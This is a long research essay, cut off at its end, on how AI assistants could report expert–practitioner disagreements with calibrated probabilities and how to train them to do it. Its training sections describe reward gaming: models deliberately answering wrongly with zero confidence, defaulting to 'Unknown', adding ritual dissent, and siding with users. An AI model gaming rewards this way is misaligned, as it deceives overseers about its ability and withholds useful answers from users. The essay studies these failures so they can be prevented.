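Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions that are relevant to this choice. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason. But Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. On political and social topics, it should try to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus".

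OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises often. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

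The edition of October 2025 has detailed rules on contested questions. In it, OpenAI (2025) set these defaults:

| Kind of question | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| A moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal | Generally give the context and the range of views without taking a stance |
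| A topic with several significant views | Give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence |
| A question with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view | Answer plainly, without false neutrality |

The same edition told models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. It ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. For medical, legal and financial matters, it told models to inform people but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

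OpenAI has since changed some defaults and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to help in difficult cases. The 2025 edition had the same problem in places, such as when it used whether tall people should be allowed to play sports as an example of a question that deserves a plain answer.

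These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models. It describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, but that instruction can come from the business that runs the chatbot. In one example from the 2025 edition, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A seed company could therefore set up a farming assistant to favour rye, much as the operators of America.gov can restrict which questions it answers.

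### Where these aims conflict

Calibration and balance lead to different answers when most of the evidence is on one side and people still disagree. If the evidence is evenly divided, the answer is the same. After the CDC changed its statement on vaccines and autism, an assistant aiming for balance could treat the official dispute as a lack of consensus and represent both views. A calibrated assistant would notice that the research hadn't changed and keep its answer.

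OpenAI's rule that attention should follow both acceptance and evidence has a similar problem, because acceptance and evidence can conflict. In 1991, many of the teachers who used facilitated communication accepted it, but no controlled test supported it. The rule also gives particular weight to views that "reliable sources" support. A grower who has weighed six harvests may not look like a reliable source, even though he has the best local data on yield.

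Respecting the user's own reasoning can also conflict with candour. A grower who reads "65%" first may stop thinking about the evidence, but leaving the figure out would withhold something she would want to know. Giving the main reasons before the estimate is a fair compromise, and it delays her by only a few seconds.

Balance is easier to measure when both sides deserve equal treatment. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposite sides, for example by asking for arguments in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model scored well on even-handedness if it answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

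| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not among the highest four |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not among the highest four |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did the grading, agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness for 92% of a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The scores show that a model can treat two sides equally even if most of its replies don't mention the other side.

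This test is reasonable for party politics but would be a bad one for facilitated communication, because a model would have to invent or omit evidence to make both sides look equally strong. A model should give calibrated estimates on the factual part of a question and balance different views on the values. For example, it should give the grower a single estimate of the yield without judging how much she should value her soil.

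### Does the advice change?

OpenAI's rule that an assistant should mention uncertainty when it should influence the user's behaviour suggests a practical test, which is to check whether the assistant's advice would change under any reasonable weighting of the sources. The user needs to see the disagreement if the advice would change, and otherwise a verdict is enough.

Suppose that a higher yield would gain the grower 100 per hectare, after the cost of seed, and failure would cost her 150. If p is the probability of a higher yield, her average gain from sowing is:

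average gain = 100 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than 150 ÷ (100 + 150), or 0.6. In general, the threshold is the loss from failure divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Under linear pooling, with weight w on the agronomists, the combined probability is 0.80w + 0.30(1 − w), or 0.30 + 0.50w. It passes 0.6 when w passes 0.6:

| Agronomists' weight | Combined probability | Average gain per hectare | Advice |
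|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −75 | Don't sow |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −12.5 | Don't sow |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | +12.5 | Sow |
| 1 | 0.80 | +50 | Sow |

Reasonable people could choose 0.5 or 0.7, so the assistant should show her the disagreement. The choice of pooling rule can also reverse the advice, even though it changes the probability only slightly. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives 0.57, so the assistant would advise against sowing. Bayesian updating from an even prior gives 0.63, so it would advise sowing.

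Now suppose that another grower with the same field values the protection that rye gives her soil at 100 per hectare, whatever happens to the maize. Success is then worth 200 and failure costs only 50, so her threshold is 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2. Even the growers' estimate is above that, so no weighting of the two groups changes the advice, and the assistant can tell her to sow.

If failure would instead cost 900 and the gain from success were still 100, the threshold would be 0.9. Both groups' estimates fall below that, so the assistant could advise against sowing.

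The evidence has to rule out some weightings as unreasonable, or the test would never permit a verdict where anyone disagreed. After the controlled tests of facilitated communication, no reasonable weighting gave the facilitators' conviction enough weight to change the advice. For the yield question, the side-by-side trials justify a fairly high weight on the agronomists, but the split field makes a weight close to 1 hard to defend. An assistant misuses the test if it narrows the range of weightings to get the answer it prefers.

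If the grower could lose the farm after one bad harvest, she should also want better odds than the formula requires. The test covers only the decision she asked about. Even when a verdict is safe, a sentence about other growers' doubts prepares her for a poor harvest and for what her neighbours will say.

If she hasn't given figures for the possible gains and losses, the assistant can ask for them or tell her the threshold in words, such as "Sowing makes sense if you'd accept this bet at 60%." It doesn't need precise figures when all plausible gains and losses lead to the same advice.

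### Experiments on false balance

When the assistant does show both sides, the layout of the reply can mislead. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, with only claims for it, with only claims against it, or on another subject. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. That belief appeared to explain the loss of certainty.

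Adding the numbers doesn't fully solve this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told people exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Despite having the full count, those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel mostly agreed and issues on which it was split.

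Stating explicitly where the weight of evidence lies seems to help. Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, found that false balance lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement on climate change, and that telling them where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay reduced this effect. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested two other remedies in three experiments with 887 people, who followed discussions between someone who rejected the science on vaccination and people who defended it. Warning the audience about false balance helped more than adding defenders.

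An assistant should therefore say which way the evidence points before it presents the two sides, and avoid pairing one quotation from each side. But these experiments mostly used subjects where the evidence strongly favours one side. The same technique could give the grower false certainty, because "the weight of evidence favours rye" would make her think that 12 trials had settled what happens in her valley.

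### How stated uncertainty affects trust

Developers may fear that people will stop trusting an assistant that admits doubt. The best evidence on public information suggests that the effect is small. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some also read a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

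Gaertig and Simmons found a similar result for advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. They preferred confident advisers, but didn't rate advisers lower for giving probabilities or ranges. An adviser can therefore sound confident while giving an uncertain estimate, for example by saying, "The chance is about 65%, and I've checked the trials behind it."

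Disagreement among experts may do more damage than other kinds of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on science communication and found that reports of expert disagreement tended to have negative effects on audiences, while technical uncertainty, such as an error range, had neutral or positive ones. This is a good reason for the assistant to explain why the groups differ. A grower who is told only that they disagree may suspect that somebody is incompetent, but if she is told that they are judging from different evidence, she has something to check.

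An assistant shouldn't aim to keep trust high, because people can trust a wrong answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The improvement seems to have come from people rejecting more of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

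None of these experiments tested how people make decisions with money or health at stake after an AI reply sets an expert's view against a practitioner's. But they cast doubt on one of OpenAI's defaults. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty in conversational words such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. That suits casual questions, but the grower's decision depends on whether the chance is above 60%, and "I think so" doesn't tell her that.

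### Separate scales for evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a method for reporting evidence and disagreement separately. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set it out in a guidance note for the panel's authors in 2010. For each finding, the authors rate two things:

- Evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency.
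- Agreement is low, medium or high.

They use both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence here is a judgment expressed in words, and the guidance warns against reading it as a probability. If they can also estimate the probability of an outcome, they use a separate likelihood scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%.

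The two ratings keep apart situations that a single figure would merge. Nine growers who all rely on the same wet spring have high agreement and limited evidence. Two careful research groups with opposite results have low agreement and perhaps robust evidence. An assistant could apply the ratings to each claim behind the grower's question:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What the reply can do |
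|---|---|---|---|
| A winter cover crop reduces soil erosion | Robust | High | State it plainly |
| The lower fields in the valley stay wet until May | Limited, because nobody has measured it | High | Accept it, and say that it comes from the people who farm there |
| A cover crop will raise the next maize yield | Medium | Low | Give both estimates and the evidence behind them |

The IPCC designed its scales for scientific literature, so including growers in the agreement rating is an adaptation. The assistant would also have to avoid rating agreement by the number of people on each side, or twelve growers would automatically outvote a few agronomists.

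In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries and 17 languages interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings. An assistant can likewise put a number beside the word, as in "probably, about 65%".

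### Three replies to the grower

Suppose that the assistant has found no hidden difference, such as drainage, that explains the gap between the agronomists and the growers. A poor reply might read:

> "There are different perspectives on cover crops. Agronomists say they can increase yields, while some local growers have had mixed experiences. Both views are valid, and results depend on many factors. You may want to speak to a local expert before deciding."

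Each sentence is defensible, but she can't use any of them because they omit how large the disagreement is, what either group saw and which factors matter. "Both views are valid" gives the trials and one bad spring equal weight and leaves out the split field, which is the growers' best evidence. The advice to speak to a local expert sends her back to the people who disagree.

A good reply to the grower with a threshold of 0.6 shows the disagreement and helps her with it:

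> "I lean towards sowing the cover crop, but it's close. The best trials compared plots side by side at 12 sites, and the agronomists put your chance of a higher yield at about 80%. Your neighbours put it at about 30%. Most of them are judging from the same wet spring, but one weighed the harvest from both halves of a split field for six years, and the half with the cover crop yielded less in five of them. I trust the trials somewhat more, so I put the chance at about 65%. At your prices, sowing pays if the chance is above 60%, so trusting your neighbours a little more would change my answer. Before buying seed, I'd ask the neighbour with the split field when he cleared his cover crop and how his soil compares with yours. If you still can't decide, you could sow half the field, which would halve the risk and let you compare the results."

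The reply gives an estimate, so it isn't evasive, and it shows how easily the advice could change. It starts with the stronger evidence and presents the growers' case at its best, without treating twelve opinions as twelve observations. It also tells her what to find out next.

The grower who values her soil at 100 per hectare, and so has a threshold of 0.2, needs a shorter answer:

> "Yes, the cover crop is worth sowing. You value the soil protection so highly that it would be worth it even if the chance of a higher yield were only 20%. Your neighbours, the most doubtful people I found, put that chance at about 30%, and the trials suggest it's higher. You could still lose some maize, so I'd clear the crop as soon as the ground will carry a tractor."

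The short reply would mislead the first grower, because its "yes" depends on a value for soil that she doesn't share. The longer reply would make the second grower work through a dispute that can't affect her choice. The short reply still mentions the growers' doubts and gives their figure, so if the second grower later decides the soil is worth less to her than she thought, she will know the answer could change.

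## Training a model to report this way

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to do the whole task, from working out why experts and practitioners disagree to writing a calibrated reply like the longer one to the grower. Researchers have trained models to do parts of it. *From Evidence to Judgment* covers diagnosing conflicts, and Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to resist repetition. Other work trains models to cover several perspectives, win a group's agreement, state honest probabilities or follow written principles. Developers could combine these methods, but no experiment shows how well that would work.

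### Covering several perspectives

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer one question from several points of view. In this method, a model writes several replies, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reply scored higher if it covered more of the perspectives on a reference list, gave perspectives that differed from one another, and followed a fixed format with lines beginning "In the perspective of".

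The training achieved its aim. On a test of coverage, one small model scored 46.7 after training, compared with 27.2 when it was only prompted to give several perspectives. But the score doesn't depend on evidence. A reply could earn full marks by giving one line to the facilitators' conviction and one to the controlled tests of facilitated communication, even though that would be false balance.

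*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) keeps two sources apart in a different way. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds two small trained components. The system asks the model what it knows before it answers, because a model that has read a document tends to repeat it. On questions that two models could answer correctly on their own, they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time after reading a document with a wrong answer. The system asks six times and uses how often each piece of knowledge comes up to estimate how reliable it is. The reply reports what the document says, what the model knows and how the two relate.

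A developer could give experts and practitioners separate voices in the same way. But asking a model the same question six times measures only its confidence in the answer, which is weak evidence of whether a grower's six-year record is sound.

### The Habermas Machine

The nearest precedent for merging many people's views into one text is the Habermas Machine. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

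1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading candidates. The rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
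5. The participants rank these statements themselves, then write private critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The participants' real rankings were also used to train the model that predicts rankings, and the statements they rated highly were used to train the model that writes statements.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine beats professionals. The critiques helped, as people in the three main sets of groups chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time.

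The groups also became less divided as more members took the same side. The gap between the shares for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points on average, but didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. Minorities, who made up 29% of a group on average, kept some influence. In an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results.

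All these figures measure what people thought of the statements, not whether the statements were true. According to the 2024 paper, the machine can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. In their January 2026 assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and put fair aggregation first. They suggest giving the system a vetted set of balanced information or letting it search the web, but warn that whoever selects the facts could unfairly silence a minority.

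### Why agreement is a risky reward

Suppose that in 1991 five teachers who used facilitated communication had put their opinions into such a system. They would have ranked "The children are writing these messages" first by a wide margin and "Nobody has yet tested who is typing" near the bottom. A model rewarded for endorsement would learn to write the first sentence, which is false. Another round of critiques wouldn't help, because nobody in the group would object.

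When the group is mixed, training for agreement rewards a model for inventing conditions that reconcile people. Agronomists and growers might all accept "Cover crops raise yields on drained land and lower them on wet land" because it implies that both groups are right. Even if drainage had nothing to do with their disagreement, that sentence would win more agreement than an accurate statement that one group is probably mistaken.

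Rewarding a model for winning endorsement can also encourage it to say very little. Tessler and colleagues expect that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements". Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, faced a similar risk with a teaching tool in which students redraft a policy to raise its predicted support. They graded the students' statements on whether they were specific, gave reasons and acknowledged other perspectives. A developer could add such grades to the reward, though a specific and well-argued statement can still be false.

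Rewarding a model for agreement is reasonable when the question is about values, such as how much maize a valley should give up to protect its soil. The reward for the factual part has to depend on what actually happened.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome:

cost = (stated probability − outcome)²

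The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a model judges many claims, of which 80% are true:

| What the model always says | Cost when the claim is true | Cost when it is false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Constant hedging costs the most here, and false certainty costs more than an honest 0.8. In general, if a claim is true with probability p and the model says q:

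average cost = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't reduce p × (1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the matter is given the evidence. It can reduce (q − p)² to zero by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score also suits an assistant that doesn't know what its users stand to gain or lose. A grower with a threshold of 0.6 gains 0.4 from success for every 0.6 she loses from failure. Other growers have different thresholds, and each sows if the stated probability is above her own. Averaging their gains and losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a reward that ranks forecasts as the Brier score does. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly derives a Brier-type reward by averaging over different risk tolerances.

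Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer along with its confidence in that answer. In their reward, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

The training questions required facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often had to judge how much it could conclude from incomplete evidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Calibration error was 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers and 0.03 for one trained with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

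The improvement was smaller on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where the error was 0.46 with the old reward and 0.21 with the new one. A separate model trained to estimate the first model's confidence did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the unfamiliar ones. Developers might get much of the benefit without retraining the assistant, though they would have to run a second model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power.

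### When a model gives up

The details of the reward matter. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

Adding a point for a correct answer solves this only if the penalty isn't too large. For a model that knows its chance p of being right, the average reward is:

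single penalty: p − p × (1 − p) = p²

double penalty: p − 2 × p × (1 − p) = p × (2p − 1)

With the double penalty, the reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they compared the double penalty with rewarding correct answers alone. On one set of questions, the double penalty cut accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones.

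Even the single penalty gives a model little reason to try a hard question, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used an equivalent reward to train a model on questions about news events. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. When the researchers added a point to the reward for a correct answer, that share fell to about 4%.

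The grower's question avoids this problem, because the harvest doesn't depend on the model's answer. The model only has to give the probability of a fixed claim, so the Brier score alone is enough. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a forecasting model this way. But someone other than the model must choose the claim, or the model could get a nearly perfect score by predicting that next year's yield will differ from this year's.

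### Training from written principles

A Brier score doesn't measure whether the reply presented the growers' case fairly or explained what would change the answer. Developers can train a model to do both using written principles, a method Anthropic researchers described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model criticises and rewrites its own drafts using a principle, then trains on the rewrites. Next, it writes pairs of drafts, and a model judges which in each pair fits the principle better. Those judgments become the reward for further training, so people don't have to compare every pair.

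A principle for reporting disagreements might read:

> "Prefer the reply that describes what each side observed and gives one estimate if the evidence supports one. Prefer a reply that reports dissent if the dissent could change what this user should do. Give no credit for the number of viewpoints, for a source's title or for agreeing with the user."

The wording matters because the judge applies it thousands of times. "Prefer the more balanced reply" would favour the poor answer, which told the grower that both views were valid. The longer principle would favour the reply that described the split field and gave 65%. For the grower who values her soil highly, it would favour the short "yes".

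The judge may share the faults that the training is meant to remove. If it ranks sources by type of institution, as most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested did, it may mark down a draft that relies on one farmer's harvest records. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges underuse a verdict of "conflicting" even when their instructions allow it, so they may prefer drafts that pick a side. A developer could check for these faults by asking agronomists and growers to rank a sample of the same drafts. If both groups prefer a draft the judge rejected, the judge is probably wrong.

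### A data set of past disputes

To reward accurate estimates, a developer needs disputes with known outcomes. Each entry would hold only what people could have known on a certain date, including the best evidence from both sides, along with a testable claim and what later happened. Two of the older cases could look like this:

| | Cumbrian sheep | Facilitated communication |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 20 June 1986 | 1991, before the controlled tests |
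| Claim | Contamination in lambs on the fells will fall below the limit within three weeks | Children will type the names of pictures that only they have seen |
| Expert evidence | Measurements in lamb, and studies of caesium in lowland clay | No controlled tests yet |
| Practitioner evidence | Farmers' knowledge of the fells and how sheep graze them | Facilitators' reports of fluent messages |
| Outcome | False | False |

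The outcomes a model is trained to predict should be measurements wherever possible. If the data set treated the 2021 guideline from NICE as proof that patients were right about graded exercise, the model would learn to predict committee decisions rather than the effects of treatment.

The same dispute can appear at several dates. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,028 events from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. On different dates before each outcome was known, the model searched the news available by then and gave probabilities. The eventual outcome determined the score for every date. Training lowered the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of new questions. These scores are higher than those in the grower's case because many questions had several possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors for all of them. Training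 on several dates worked better than training on one.

For facilitated communication, the dates could be 1991 and 1994. The claim is false at both dates, but the evidence available by 1994 justifies much more confidence that it is false. A model that firmly rejected the claim on the 1991 evidence would score well on this entry, but it would score poorly overall if it gave equally firm verdicts in many disputes with such thin evidence.

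Ye and colleagues also separate errors in finding the evidence from errors in drawing a probability from it. If an assistant tells the grower 80%, it may have missed the farmer with the split field, or found him and given his record too little weight. A developer would need to know which, because better search would fix only the first problem.

### Leaked outcomes

A language model has probably read how the Cumbrian dispute ended, so its 1986 forecast would rely partly on knowing the outcome. Telling it to forget doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model may avoid mentioning later facts in its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. A developer who reads the reasoning could therefore miss their influence on the forecast.

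Search results can also reveal later events, even when the search is restricted to older pages. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that date only because of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Training questions can leak the answer too. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to generate questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions they selected included the answer, although the instructions prohibited it. Training on questions that contained their answers made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

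Several defences exist, but none is complete:

- *Do Your Own Research* (2026) blocks certain websites, removes pages dated after the cut-off, and has another model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome.
- *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to use only evidence from before a given date.
- *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much leaks have improved a model's score and adjusts the score accordingly.

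The safest cases are those resolved after the model's training data ends. A developer could list disputes with a trial already running, record both sides' evidence now and wait for the results. This would also avoid the selection bias of published cases. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live events and improved a model's forecasts over eight days, but a split-field trial takes at least a season and a medical trial may take years.

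### Too few settled disputes

Nobody seems to have counted how many disputes between experts and practitioners have ended clearly, but the number is probably small compared with the 52,183 questions that Chandak and colleagues generated from news. Small differences in probability are hard to learn from so few cases. Suppose that the true chance of a higher yield is 0.65, and that one model always gives 0.65 while another gives 0.55. At the grower's prices, the two models would lead to opposite advice, but their average Brier scores differ by only 0.01. In a single case, the better model's score is better by 0.08 if the yield rises and worse by 0.12 if it doesn't, so luck can easily outweigh the average difference. A developer would need about 360 independent cases before the expected advantage was twice its standard error.

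For comparison, Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of medical articles and found only 284 clear results, many of which probably didn't involve a disagreement between practitioners and experts.

Invented cases could supplement the real ones. A programmer could create thousands of imaginary valleys, decide how drainage affects maize in each, and generate trial results and farmers' memories from those rules. The programmer would know the true probability exactly, and the outcomes couldn't already be in any model's training data. But a model trained on these valleys would learn the programmer's assumptions about how farmers remember harvests, so it would still need testing on real disputes.

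Some disputes may never settle, such as the one over ME/CFS. A developer can still take measurable claims from it, such as how far patients will walk in six minutes after a year of treatment. Nobody can score an answer about which definition of recovery matters more, so that part of the reply has to rely on written principles and people's judgment. If the data set left out unsettled disputes, the model would get no practice on many of the questions where users most need help. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar questions suggest that its calibration might not carry over to those questions either.

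### How the training could go wrong

A model may learn to hedge everything. If practitioners are right in 20% of disputes, a model that gives them a 20% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this, while a measure of calibration alone doesn't. The constant 20% scores 0.16 on average. A model that correctly gave practitioners a 68% chance in a quarter of the disputes and a 4% chance in the rest would score about 0.08. Hedging in words is harder to catch, because a phrase like "results may vary" can't be given a Brier score. The developer therefore has to require a number during training, even if the finished assistant doesn't always show it.

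The opposite fault is false certainty. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. Ye and colleagues found another cause of distorted probabilities. A common training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of those scores. This division can change which probability is rewarded most, so they left it out. With the division, the model picked the most likely outcome about as often as without it, but its probabilities were worse, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

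A model may also learn to favour the user's side, especially if users' ratings are part of the reward, because a grower may rate a reply highly for agreeing with her neighbours. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that when users dispute the evidence, models fail in ways they don't under neutral questioning. One remedy is to train on pairs of questions that are identical except that a grower asks one and an agronomist asks the other, and to penalise any difference between the two estimates. Both questions in a pair must contain the same evidence, because a new fact such as flooding should change the estimate.

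Finally, if mentioning practitioners earns points, the model may learn to write "However, some growers have had mixed experiences" under every answer. The fixed format that Fu and colleagues reward could encourage this. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains a model by having it respond to objections, and shows that the content of the objections matters. Removing that content, along with the training signals that depended on it, reduced the improvement by roughly half to two thirds. The trained model also accepted objections about as often as they were right. In training, it accepted 41.8% of objections and 39.5% were right, while on a separate test it accepted 62.0% and 60.4% were right. A model that accepted objections out of habit wouldn't have accepted more of them when more were right.

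A developer can test for ritual dissent by changing the evidence behind it. In the grower's case, the split field lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.57. The developer could reverse the record, so that the covered half yielded more in five years out of six. If that result is three times as likely when a cover crop helps as when it doesn't, the odds rise from 4 to 12 and the probability to 0.92. If the model describes the farmer's record in both cases but gives the same estimate, it has learned to mention the record without using it as evidence.

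## Testing reports against the standards of deliberative democracy

A Brier score measures how accurate a model's estimates are, but a model could score well and still misdescribe what the growers think. Political scientists have designed measures of how well people discuss public questions in parliaments and citizens' forums. A developer could adapt some of them to assess an assistant's reply to one farmer.

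### Coding what speakers say

The Discourse Quality Index comes from *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003). It follows Habermas's view that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences after a free exchange of reasons. Coders go through a debate speech by speech and pick out each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't be done. They then code it in seven categories:

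| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to a group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
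| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position | 2: proposes a compromise on the matter at hand |

A justification is complete if the speaker gives a reason and shows how it supports the demand. In a House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998, one MP argued for taxing men and women separately because this would help abused women find the courage to leave. That is one complete justification, so it scores 2. Another MP asked the government to keep supporting a fair-play programme but didn't say why, which scores 0.

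Two coders independently made 504 judgments about the 56 relevant speeches in that debate and agreed on 461, or 91.5%. Some of these judgments were easy, because nobody complained of an interruption or offered a compromise. On the level of justification, they agreed only 73.2% of the time. Both coders had helped to develop the index, so outsiders might agree less often. Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity, which Habermas also requires, because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants.

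Two features of the index would cause problems if a developer applied it to an assistant unchanged. First, it rewards complete justifications, which can still be false, as many of the arguments for facilitated communication were. Second, coders reward courtesy towards an objection even if the speaker doesn't answer it. In the Commons debate, a minister earned the top code by calling an opponent's question important and saying it was under review. An assistant could earn the same code by writing "The growers raise an important point" without changing its estimate.

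### Fishkin's conditions for a deliberative poll

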